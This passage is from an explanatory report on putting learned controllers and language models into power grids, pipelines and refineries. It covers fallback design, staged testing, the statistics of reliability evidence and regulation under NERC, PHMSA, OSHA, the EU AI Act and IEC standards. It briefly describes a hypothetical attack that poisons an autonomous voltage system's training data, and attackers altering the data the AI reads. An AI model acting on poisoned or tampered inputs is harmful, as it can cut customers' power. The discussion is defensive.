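| 118 substations, with unexpected line failures and batteries | 4% | 28% |

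On the largest grid, even the better version lasted only about eight days. Training stopped after 48 hours, so better results are possible, but real transmission grids can have thousands of connection points. The tasks also include only random failures, not every loss the N-1 standard covers.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained a version of PPO with explicit safety limits on the smallest grid. It controlled the grid poorly and overloaded lines more severely than versions without those limits, probably because the task had become too hard to learn. The limits also applied only to totals over a whole run, and a cap on the total number of overloads does not prevent a single serious one.

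Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, did much better on a 14-substation grid by combining learning with a search that simulates the consequences of possible actions. Their best version survived 98.43 per cent of the steps in four-week runs. That is an excellent benchmark score, but if the failed runs ended halfway through on average, about one run in 32 would have ended in a blackout. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is not enough by itself, and suggest that the search and physical rules may contribute more than the learned policy.

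### Falling back without a jolt

A fallback needs a trigger, a way to transfer control and something competent to take over. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as a drop in performance. Other sensible triggers are missing or outdated data, a late response from the AI and repeated blocks by the physical check. Al-Refai and colleagues add that developers should define the conditions a system is meant for and design it to fall back outside those conditions. For the furnace, a type of crude oil that was absent from the training data might trigger the fallback.

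Transferring control from the AI to a basic controller can itself disturb the plant, because the controller's running sum of past errors may be out of date. Suppose the AI is holding a fuel valve 62 per cent open when it fails. The controller adds 6 points for the present error to only 40 from the stored sum, which dates from last month. The valve would jump to 46 per cent.

To prevent this, the standby controller keeps adjusting its stored sum so that its output matches the actual valve position. Here it sets the sum's contribution to 56, so its output is also 62 when it takes over. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. If the AI has already moved the valve to a dangerous position, bumpless transfer is the wrong choice because the new controller would start from there. The valve needs to jump to a safe position instead.

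Holding the last setting is not always safe. If demand on a grid is rising by 50 megawatts a minute and dispatch freezes for ten minutes, reserves have to cover 500 megawatts. Falling back on conventional dispatch would be better because it keeps following demand.

When an AI stops controlling a process, the worst default is to sound an alarm and leave the problem to an operator. Suppose a furnace is at 410°C and warming by 2 degrees a minute when the AI stops, so the safety system will trip in five minutes. An operator who needs three minutes to find the cause, and three more for a cut in fuel to work, cannot prevent the trip. The operator may also be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned, and Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some emergency tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career.

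When the AI stops, it is safer for a conventional controller to stabilize the process before the operator takes over. The screen should show why the AI stopped, what it last changed and how long the conventional controller can keep the process stable. Operators still need a way to take manual control if they choose. Cassiadoro and colleagues list this among the conditions for control rooms to accept a new tool.

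The backup also needs maintenance. If engineers leave an advanced process control (APC) model untouched for three years while AI runs the unit, the model will be out of date when anyone needs it. In Rosenthal's tests, conventional control was the better choice even before anything failed. When a disturbance hit the column, the language model's error was about ten times that of conventional control.

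### From simulator to closed loop

Companies can introduce a controller in stages, giving it more influence only after it passes the tests for its current stage. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on equipment built for testing, then running realistic tests with real hardware before moving to production. The Fadhili agents were trained in a simulator and then took over their unit in three phases.

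A simulator can create emergencies that nobody would risk in a plant. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide whether a controller is ready to move from the simulator to a plant. Their program tests the controller under combinations of sensor noise, delays and drift, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. It then approves the controller, rejects it or makes no decision, in which case a conventional controller runs the process.

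Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulated papermaking and a standard simulated chemical plant. It wrongly approved unsafe controllers 4.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. Its statistical guarantee is weaker, allowing up to a 10 per cent chance that a controller is both unsafe and approved. A controller counts as safe if it fails in no more than 5 per cent of the specified scenarios, a rate that would be far too high for most plants. The guarantee covers only those scenarios and controllers of the same general kind as those used to calibrate the test, so a company buying a different supplier's controller could not rely on it.

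The next step is shadow mode, which reveals missing data, slow responses and absurd commands, but not faults that appear only when the controller's output changes the plant, such as the furnace's growing temperature swings. It also can't show whether the controller or the operator made the better choice when they differed. If the controller's output was 95 per cent fuel and the operator chose 90, the records contain only the result of 90.

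Advisory mode produces some real results, but operators may soften or delay the moves the AI recommends. In a limited closed loop, the AI makes the moves itself, within limits that keep the possible damage small. On the furnace, it might control only the fuel, by no more than 2 points either way, during day shifts when engineers are present. A useful first test is to make a small deliberate change and see whether the temperature responds as the model predicts.

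Tight limits can also hide a fault. If the AI's corrections are too strong, a 2-point limit may keep the resulting swings small and harmless until engineers relax it. They should therefore check how often the AI's output reaches the limit before relaxing it.

### How much testing is enough?

Even a flawless trial proves less than it seems to. If a controller fails at random at an average rate of r times an hour, then:

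chance of no failures in n hours = e^(−r × n)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when r × n is about 3. After n hours without a failure, a company can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below 3/n.

The first closed-loop trial at Yokkaichi lasted 35 days, or 840 hours. Even if nothing went wrong, a trial of that length rules out only rates above one failure in 280 hours, or about 12 days. A year without a failure rules out rates above one failure in four months. Showing that the rate is below one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a failure, or 3.4 years. If the controller fails once, the total rises to about 47,000 hours, or 5.4 years.

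Ten identical units would accumulate 30,000 hours in about four months, but those hours could be added together only if the units' failures were independent. A flaw that appears only in freezing weather would affect all ten at once, and a trial from May to August would miss it. Simulators can produce 30,000 hours much faster, but they cannot reveal their own errors.

For rare events, counting events is more useful than counting hours of operation. To show that a controller mishandles fewer than 1 per cent of overloads, a grid company needs it to handle about 300 in a row without a mistake. At two overloads a week, that takes almost three years.

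Testing separate barriers individually can make it manageable to show that a system is safe. Suppose 3,000 hours of running, about four months, show that the AI issues a dangerous command less than once in 1,000 hours. Suppose an independent check then stops all 300 dangerous test commands, which shows that it misses fewer than 1 per cent. Together, the AI and the check should let a dangerous command through less than about once in 100,000 hours. Showing that by running the complete system would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years.

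The saving holds only if the furnace's physical model and the AI fail independently. The model might stop all 300 test commands when the sensor works, yet miss an unsafe command when the sensor is faulty, because both the model and the AI rely on the same false reading. Tests should therefore include false sensor readings.

### Testing again after every change

Engineers retrain a model to keep up with changes in the plant, but the retrained model may behave differently, so the old model's record is only weak evidence of the new one's reliability. If a company retrains every month, no version runs for more than about 730 hours. Even if a version runs that long without failing, the data support an upper bound on its failure rate of only about one failure per 240 hours.

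CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend updating models regularly and validating them. Engineers could first test a new version on a fixed set of cases that includes every past failure, then run it in shadow mode beside the old one. The new version could then take over within narrow limits, while engineers keep the old one ready to restore. Engineers need to repeat the same tests after a change to a sensor, a valve or the process, even if the model is unchanged.

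A supplier can also change a system without the plant's knowledge. Rosenthal warns that companies hosting language models may update them without notice. In those experiments, the host ran the model with step-by-step reasoning on, even though it was set to off. Contracts can require notice of changes, but a plant also needs to record which version produced each command and regularly run a few standard tests.

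Because the learned model will keep changing, most of the safety case should rest on parts that change rarely, such as the bounds, the backup controller and the safety system. These parts also need retesting when they or the plant change. For example, after a refinery cleans its furnace tubes, the same fuel heats the oil more, so a physics-based check that engineers tuned for dirty tubes will predict temperatures that are too low.

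## What do regulators and standards require, and who is responsible?

Energy companies in North America and Europe must follow many rules about how they run their equipment, but few of those rules mention AI. Most apply whatever software a company uses, such as requirements to keep the grid stable or to staff the control room with qualified people. Most official guidance on AI in control is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, but its duties for high-risk systems in energy supply do not start until 2 December 2027. If an AI recommendation causes damage, the company that runs the equipment will usually be held responsible, while the supplier's duties depend largely on its contract.

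| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Power grids | Gas | Oil pipelines | Refineries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-agency guidance, December 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NERC standards, North America | Yes | High-voltage grid, not local distribution | No | No | No |
| Pipeline control-room rules, United States | Yes | No | Pipelines | Yes | No |
| Process safety rule, United States | Yes | No | Many processing plants | No | Yes |
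| AI Act duties for high-risk systems, EU | From 2 December 2027 | Safety components | Safety components | Not listed | Not listed |
| Ofgem guidance, Great Britain | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IEC 61508 and 61511, international | Only if a law, regulator or contract requires them | Mainly power stations | Processing plants | Some shutdown systems | Yes |

### What nine agencies advise

The most complete official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight other agencies co-wrote. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. For instance, a refinery that wanted a learned model for its furnace would train operators to check the model against other instruments, ask whether advanced process control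 (APC) could do the job, decide who is responsible for the model, and keep a way to run the furnace without it.

The agencies tell companies to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", citing safety and delay. This still allows some AI in closed-loop mode, since the document also advises companies whose AI updates control logic to add safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points where a person can step in. The agencies do not say how much time the person needs.

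The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people or property. The advice clearly rules out a language model that decides whether to shut down a furnace and allows one that drafts a maintenance report. It is harder to tell whether the advice allows a model that summarises alarms for an operator deciding on a shutdown. The operator makes the decision, but the agencies also warn that false information can lead people to make unsafe decisions.

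Learned models already control equipment without a person approving each move at Fadhili, Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and the Big West refinery in Utah. These plants would break no rule by departing from the guidance, and only Big West is in a country whose agencies signed it. The models that control their equipment are also not language models. Some of what the companies describe fits the guidance well. Yokkaichi moved in steps from using AI for advice to letting it control equipment, and kept its interlocks. Operators at Big West can switch the AI off.

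The advice to keep a human in the loop is more practical if it means setting tight limits on the AI and having a person who can stop it. Taken literally, it would require an operator at Yokkaichi to approve every valve movement, which is close to the manual work that the AI replaced. The companies have not published the conditions under which control returns from their AI to operators, so outsiders cannot judge how well the plants meet even the weaker reading.

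The guidance is most useful on suppliers. CISA and its partners advise companies to negotiate contracts that make suppliers explain the AI features in their products and let operators disable them. A supplier should also tell its customers if it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A company may have no right to any of this unless its contract includes it. The company should also log the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from an operator's.

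### How NERC's standards apply to AI

NERC writes reliability standards for the North American grid, and FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them in the United States. More than 1,800 registered companies and other bodies must follow the standards that apply to them. According to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, the standards cover the bulk power system but not local distribution. A learned model that controls voltage on neighbourhood lines could therefore fall outside the standards.

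**Authority.** NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires each transmission operator (a company, not the person at the desk) to maintain reliability through its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* sets out a similar duty for reliability coordinators.

NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so an order that software sent to another company without human involvement would not seem to qualify. The standard does not require that people carry out a company's own actions, and grid companies have long acted through automatic controls. If a learned model switched a company's own lines, the switching would probably count as the company's action under the standard, and the company would be responsible for the result.

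A company that receives a bad instruction has limited grounds to refuse it. The version of AESO's *Transmission Operations* that takes effect in Alberta, Canada, in 2028 requires local grid companies and some smaller generators to comply unless, for example, the action is physically impossible or unsafe. Suspecting that the sender's software has made a mistake would not be enough by itself.

**Certification.** NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators to staff their real-time control positions with certified operators. An uncertified trainee may help only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position. A footnote in the earlier 2011 version says the certified operator has "ultimate responsibility" for the tasks.

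The standard has no equivalent rule for software. A program could do far more of the operator's work than a trainee does, and would not have to pass any test, as long as a certified person is on shift. NERC expects companies to produce certificates and work schedules as evidence of compliance. These records show who was on shift, but not how much of the work that person did or understood.

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires companies to list their real-time reliability tasks and train operators for them. If an AI tool changes one of those tasks, the training should change too. FERC recounts that the task force investigating the 2003 blackout urged NERC to require training in recognising and responding to abnormal behaviour by automation. Practice with faulty AI advice would be a natural way to apply that recommendation today, but the standard leaves companies to design their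 own programmes.

By contrast, NERC's comments of April 2024 suggest that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, and could adjust protection settings that people now change by hand. Using less experienced operators this way might ease a shortage of skilled staff, but it would also put the people least able to spot a bad recommendation in charge of approving it. The comments are a preliminary list of possible benefits, which NERC compiled partly from AI-generated material, so they should not be treated as a considered policy on control rooms.

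One NERC standard requires grid companies to have a monitor that tells operators when the alarm program has failed, a warning that FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003. The standard doesn't name a technology, so it would presumably also apply if a company used a learned model to process its alarms. But the monitor only has to detect that the program has failed, so the requirement doesn't cover a model that keeps running but ranks a vital alarm as unimportant.

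### Cybersecurity rules and what NERC has done since 2024

NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, apply to AI in the same indirect way. FERC describes them as results-based because they specify what companies must protect but leave the choice of technology to the companies. If a learned model runs on a computer that the standards cover, the company must protect it like any other program on that computer.

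The standards sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact, and systems outside the high and medium groups get much less protection. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing is now outside those two groups. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved stronger rules for low-impact facilities, because an attack on many of them at once could do much more harm than an attack on one. Even so, the Roadmap says many basic controls will remain optional at these facilities.

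Another gap concerns the data an AI would use. CIP requires companies to protect the confidentiality and integrity of data that passes between control centres, but not of data sent from a power station or substation to a control centre. Measurements and automatic generation control (AGC) signals often cross telephone companies' networks, sometimes unencrypted. An attacker could alter the readings in transit without tampering with the model. NERC recommends work on a standard to close this gap.

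The Roadmap includes a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker poisons the data used to train an autonomous voltage system, which then moves the voltage controls on several transformers back and forth until customers lose power. NERC proposes no rule specific to AI in response. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, reports an industry survey that ranked attacks on AI tools 18th among 21 security risks. Of the 88 responses, 43 indicated fatigue with the number of risks, so the exact rank means little. The ranking also covers only security, so it leaves out models that go wrong without an attacker, as in most of the failures described earlier.

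NERC has also written about AI in operations directly. In November 2024 it published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations. A white paper can inform companies and influence later standards, but NERC cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. Two later projects could have more practical effect or are easy to mistake for rules on AI control:

- *Cloud services.* Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), from an American law firm, describes a proposed "100-series" of CIP standards that would suit cloud and third-party systems better. This matters for AI because suppliers often host models on their own computers. By July 2026 NERC had given its work on cloud services high priority, and informal comments were open until 21 August.
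- *Data centres.* Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), from another law firm, reports that NERC must file new or modified standards by 31 December 2026. These deal with the effect of large computing sites on the grid as customers. They do not govern AI that helps to run it.

### Pipelines and refineries in the United States

US control room rules are more detailed for pipelines than for the power grid. Section 192.631 of the federal pipeline regulations covers gas, and section 195.446 covers oil and other hazardous liquids. PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, issued both in December 2009, but companies did not have to implement them until after the Marshall rupture of July 2010.

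The regulations define a controller as a qualified individual who remotely monitors and controls safety-related operations, and who has authority and accountability for them. Software cannot be a controller under that definition, although nothing in it stops a company from letting software start a pump. Several of the duties would affect a company that added AI:

- It must define the controller's authority, and name who else may direct or overrule the controller's technical actions.
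- It must check that screens match the equipment in the field after changes that affect safety.
- Every month, it must identify safety-related points with false alarms, suppressed alarms or values that someone has entered by hand.
- Every year, it must test its plan for running the pipeline manually and review how much work each controller has.
- It must train controllers for abnormal conditions with a simulator or a tabletop exercise.
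- After a reportable accident, it must review whether control-room actions contributed.

Some smaller gas companies have to meet only part of this list. For the rest, the yearly test of manual operation helps protect against the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The duty to name who can overrule a controller is less useful than it looks, because it applies only to people. Suppose a learned model classifies a leak alarm as probable column separation and moves it to the bottom of the screen. The controller may never read the alarm, even though nobody has overruled the controller or suppressed the alarm in the usual sense.

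Refineries and many gas plants come under a different rule, the process safety standard of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. It does not mention AI either, but it requires a company to assess the hazards before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, unless the change is a like-for-like replacement. Moving a learned model from advisory to closed-loop mode would be hard to describe as like-for-like. Retraining the same model every month is a less clear case, and a company could decide that it needs no new assessment.

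States can also examine how their utilities use AI, as in New York's audit. An audit can establish which systems are in service and who approves their output, which regulators need to know before writing a sensible rule. It does not set a limit on closed-loop control, and its findings would not apply to an oil refinery or a utility in another state.

### When the EU treats AI as high-risk

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not oil. AI in an oil pipeline or refinery could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that already needs an independent safety assessment. Duties for AI in such products start later, on 2 August 2028.

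How the Act applies to AI in electricity and gas depends largely on what counts as a safety component. The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, defines one as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned model that detects gas leaks fits both descriptions. A model that dispatches power stations fits only the broader one, because its failure could damage equipment but the grid needs dispatch to function.

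On the narrow reading, a model that only raises alarms could be subject to strict duties while a model that controls power stations is not. The introductory text helps courts interpret the Act but cannot override its articles, so a company would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading. The 2024 text exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but only if they do not materially influence decisions. A program that recommends how to relieve an overloaded line is meant to influence a decision, so it may not qualify.

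Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Another article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

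This is the closest any of these laws comes to the conditions for useful approval. But awareness is a weak remedy, since warnings alone did little to help the students in the Berlin experiments. The articles also set no minimum time for a decision and do not require a company to measure how many bad recommendations its operators catch. A regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if the operator has no time to exercise it, but nobody can yet test that argument under these duties.

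The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the start of the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including energy supply. Under the 2024 text, high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Combined with the delay, such an exemption matters in energy because control systems can stay in use for decades.

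### Ofgem's guidance

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Ofgem, which regulates its electricity and gas markets, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in 2025. Ofgem asks companies to govern AI properly, manage its risks proportionately and ensure staff have the right skills. The guidance creates no new duties, and existing licences and safety law still apply. However, a company that ignored the guidance might find it harder to justify its actions to Ofgem after an accident. Ofgem does not regulate oil refineries.

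### What the functional safety standards allow

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Regulators commonly treat both as good practice, though neither is a law. Many refineries and gas plants follow IEC 61511 for their safety instrumented systems.

The standards grade safety functions by how rarely they fail when the plant needs them. A function at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 fails between one time in ten and one in a hundred. At SIL 2 the range is one in a hundred to one in a thousand, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A company may depart from that recommendation if it can justify doing so, and the recommendation doesn't cover every possible use of a learned model.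 But a company that put one inside a shutdown system would need a lot of evidence to justify it.

IEC 61511 does not, however, forbid AI from running the process outside the safety system, as it does at Yokkaichi. The standard requires the safety system to be sufficiently independent of the ordinary control system. Unless a company builds the control system to the safety standard, it cannot assume that the system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

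A company cannot take credit in its safety calculation for a supplier's claim that an AI controller fails less often than once in 100,000 hours. The company must also justify whatever failure rate it does assume, and a trial of a few years is too short to establish a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours. Engineers have decades of records to support such a figure for conventional controllers, but the records for machine-learned controllers cover only a few years and a few plants.

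### An approval within the allotted minute

Suppose an American transmission company uses a supplier's AI to recommend cheaper dispatch. A line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts and is carrying 1,060, but its meter has frozen at 950. The AI recommends moving 120 megawatts of generation to the line's sending end. Each megawatt moved adds 0.4 megawatts to the line's flow, so the AI predicts a flow of 998, just within the limit. Company rules give the operator one minute to respond. The operator checks the screen, which shows the same frozen 950, and approves after 40 seconds. The flow rises to 1,108 megawatts, a relay disconnects the line, and customers using 180 megawatts lose power for 12 minutes.

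**The operator** holds a NERC certificate, was responsible for the task and followed the company's procedure. NERC enforces its standards against registered companies, so it would not fine this person, though the employer might still blame the operator. CISA and its partners say that humans are responsible for functional safety but do not say which humans, so this could mean the person who pressed the button or the manager who set the time limit.

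The company had the duty to keep the grid reliable, and it chose the one-minute limit, the single meter and the supplier. NERC could examine whether it exceeded a limit or handled bad data poorly. But none of the standards described here sets a minimum time for reviewing AI advice or requires a test with planted errors, so the company could show valid certificates, complete training records and good cybersecurity even though its approval step could not work. It might have broken a rule by overloading the line but not by designing that step.

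**The supplier** does not become a NERC-registered company by selling software to one. Its duties come mainly from the contract, which may cap its liability. If it had seen the same fault in another customer's control room a month earlier, the guidance says it should have warned its other customers, but no NERC standard required it to. An injured customer might sue, and a court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the software, the meter or the company's use of both.

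Regulators may never hear of the event. NERC's general reporting standard covers uncontrolled losses of 300 megawatts or more for at least 15 minutes at a large utility, and this event is below both thresholds. NERC's cybersecurity standard covers attacks and attempted attacks, and this event was neither. RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026) notes that NERC received one qualifying report under that standard for 2025. That count does not show how often software misleads operators, because such events do not qualify.

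The result would differ for pipelines and refineries. An American oil pipeline company must generally report a spill of five gallons (19 litres) or more, and then review the control room's part in it. If the controller stopped the pumps just before the pipe broke, there would be no spill to report. At a refinery, OSHA's rule requires the company to investigate a near miss that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. It is the only one of these American rules that would apply to a bad recommendation before it did serious harm, but the company keeps the findings and does not routinely send them to the regulator.

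In the EU after December 2027, the first dispute would be over whether the dispatch model was a safety component. If it was, the supplier would have had to design it so that people could oversee it effectively, and the company would have had to give the operator the means to do so. The supplier would also have to report serious incidents, including a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A 12-minute power cut is probably neither serious nor irreversible. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They would help a person injured by defective software, but not a company seeking compensation for a damaged transformer.

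Regulators could close the reporting gap without first deciding which uses of AI are acceptable. They could require a report whenever an operator approves an automated recommendation and equipment then trips or exceeds a safety limit, regardless of how many customers lose power. The report would need to include the software's version, the data it used, how long the operator had to decide, and what the operator could see. In this case, it would show that the operator and the AI had relied on the same frozen meter, and other companies using the software could check their own meters.
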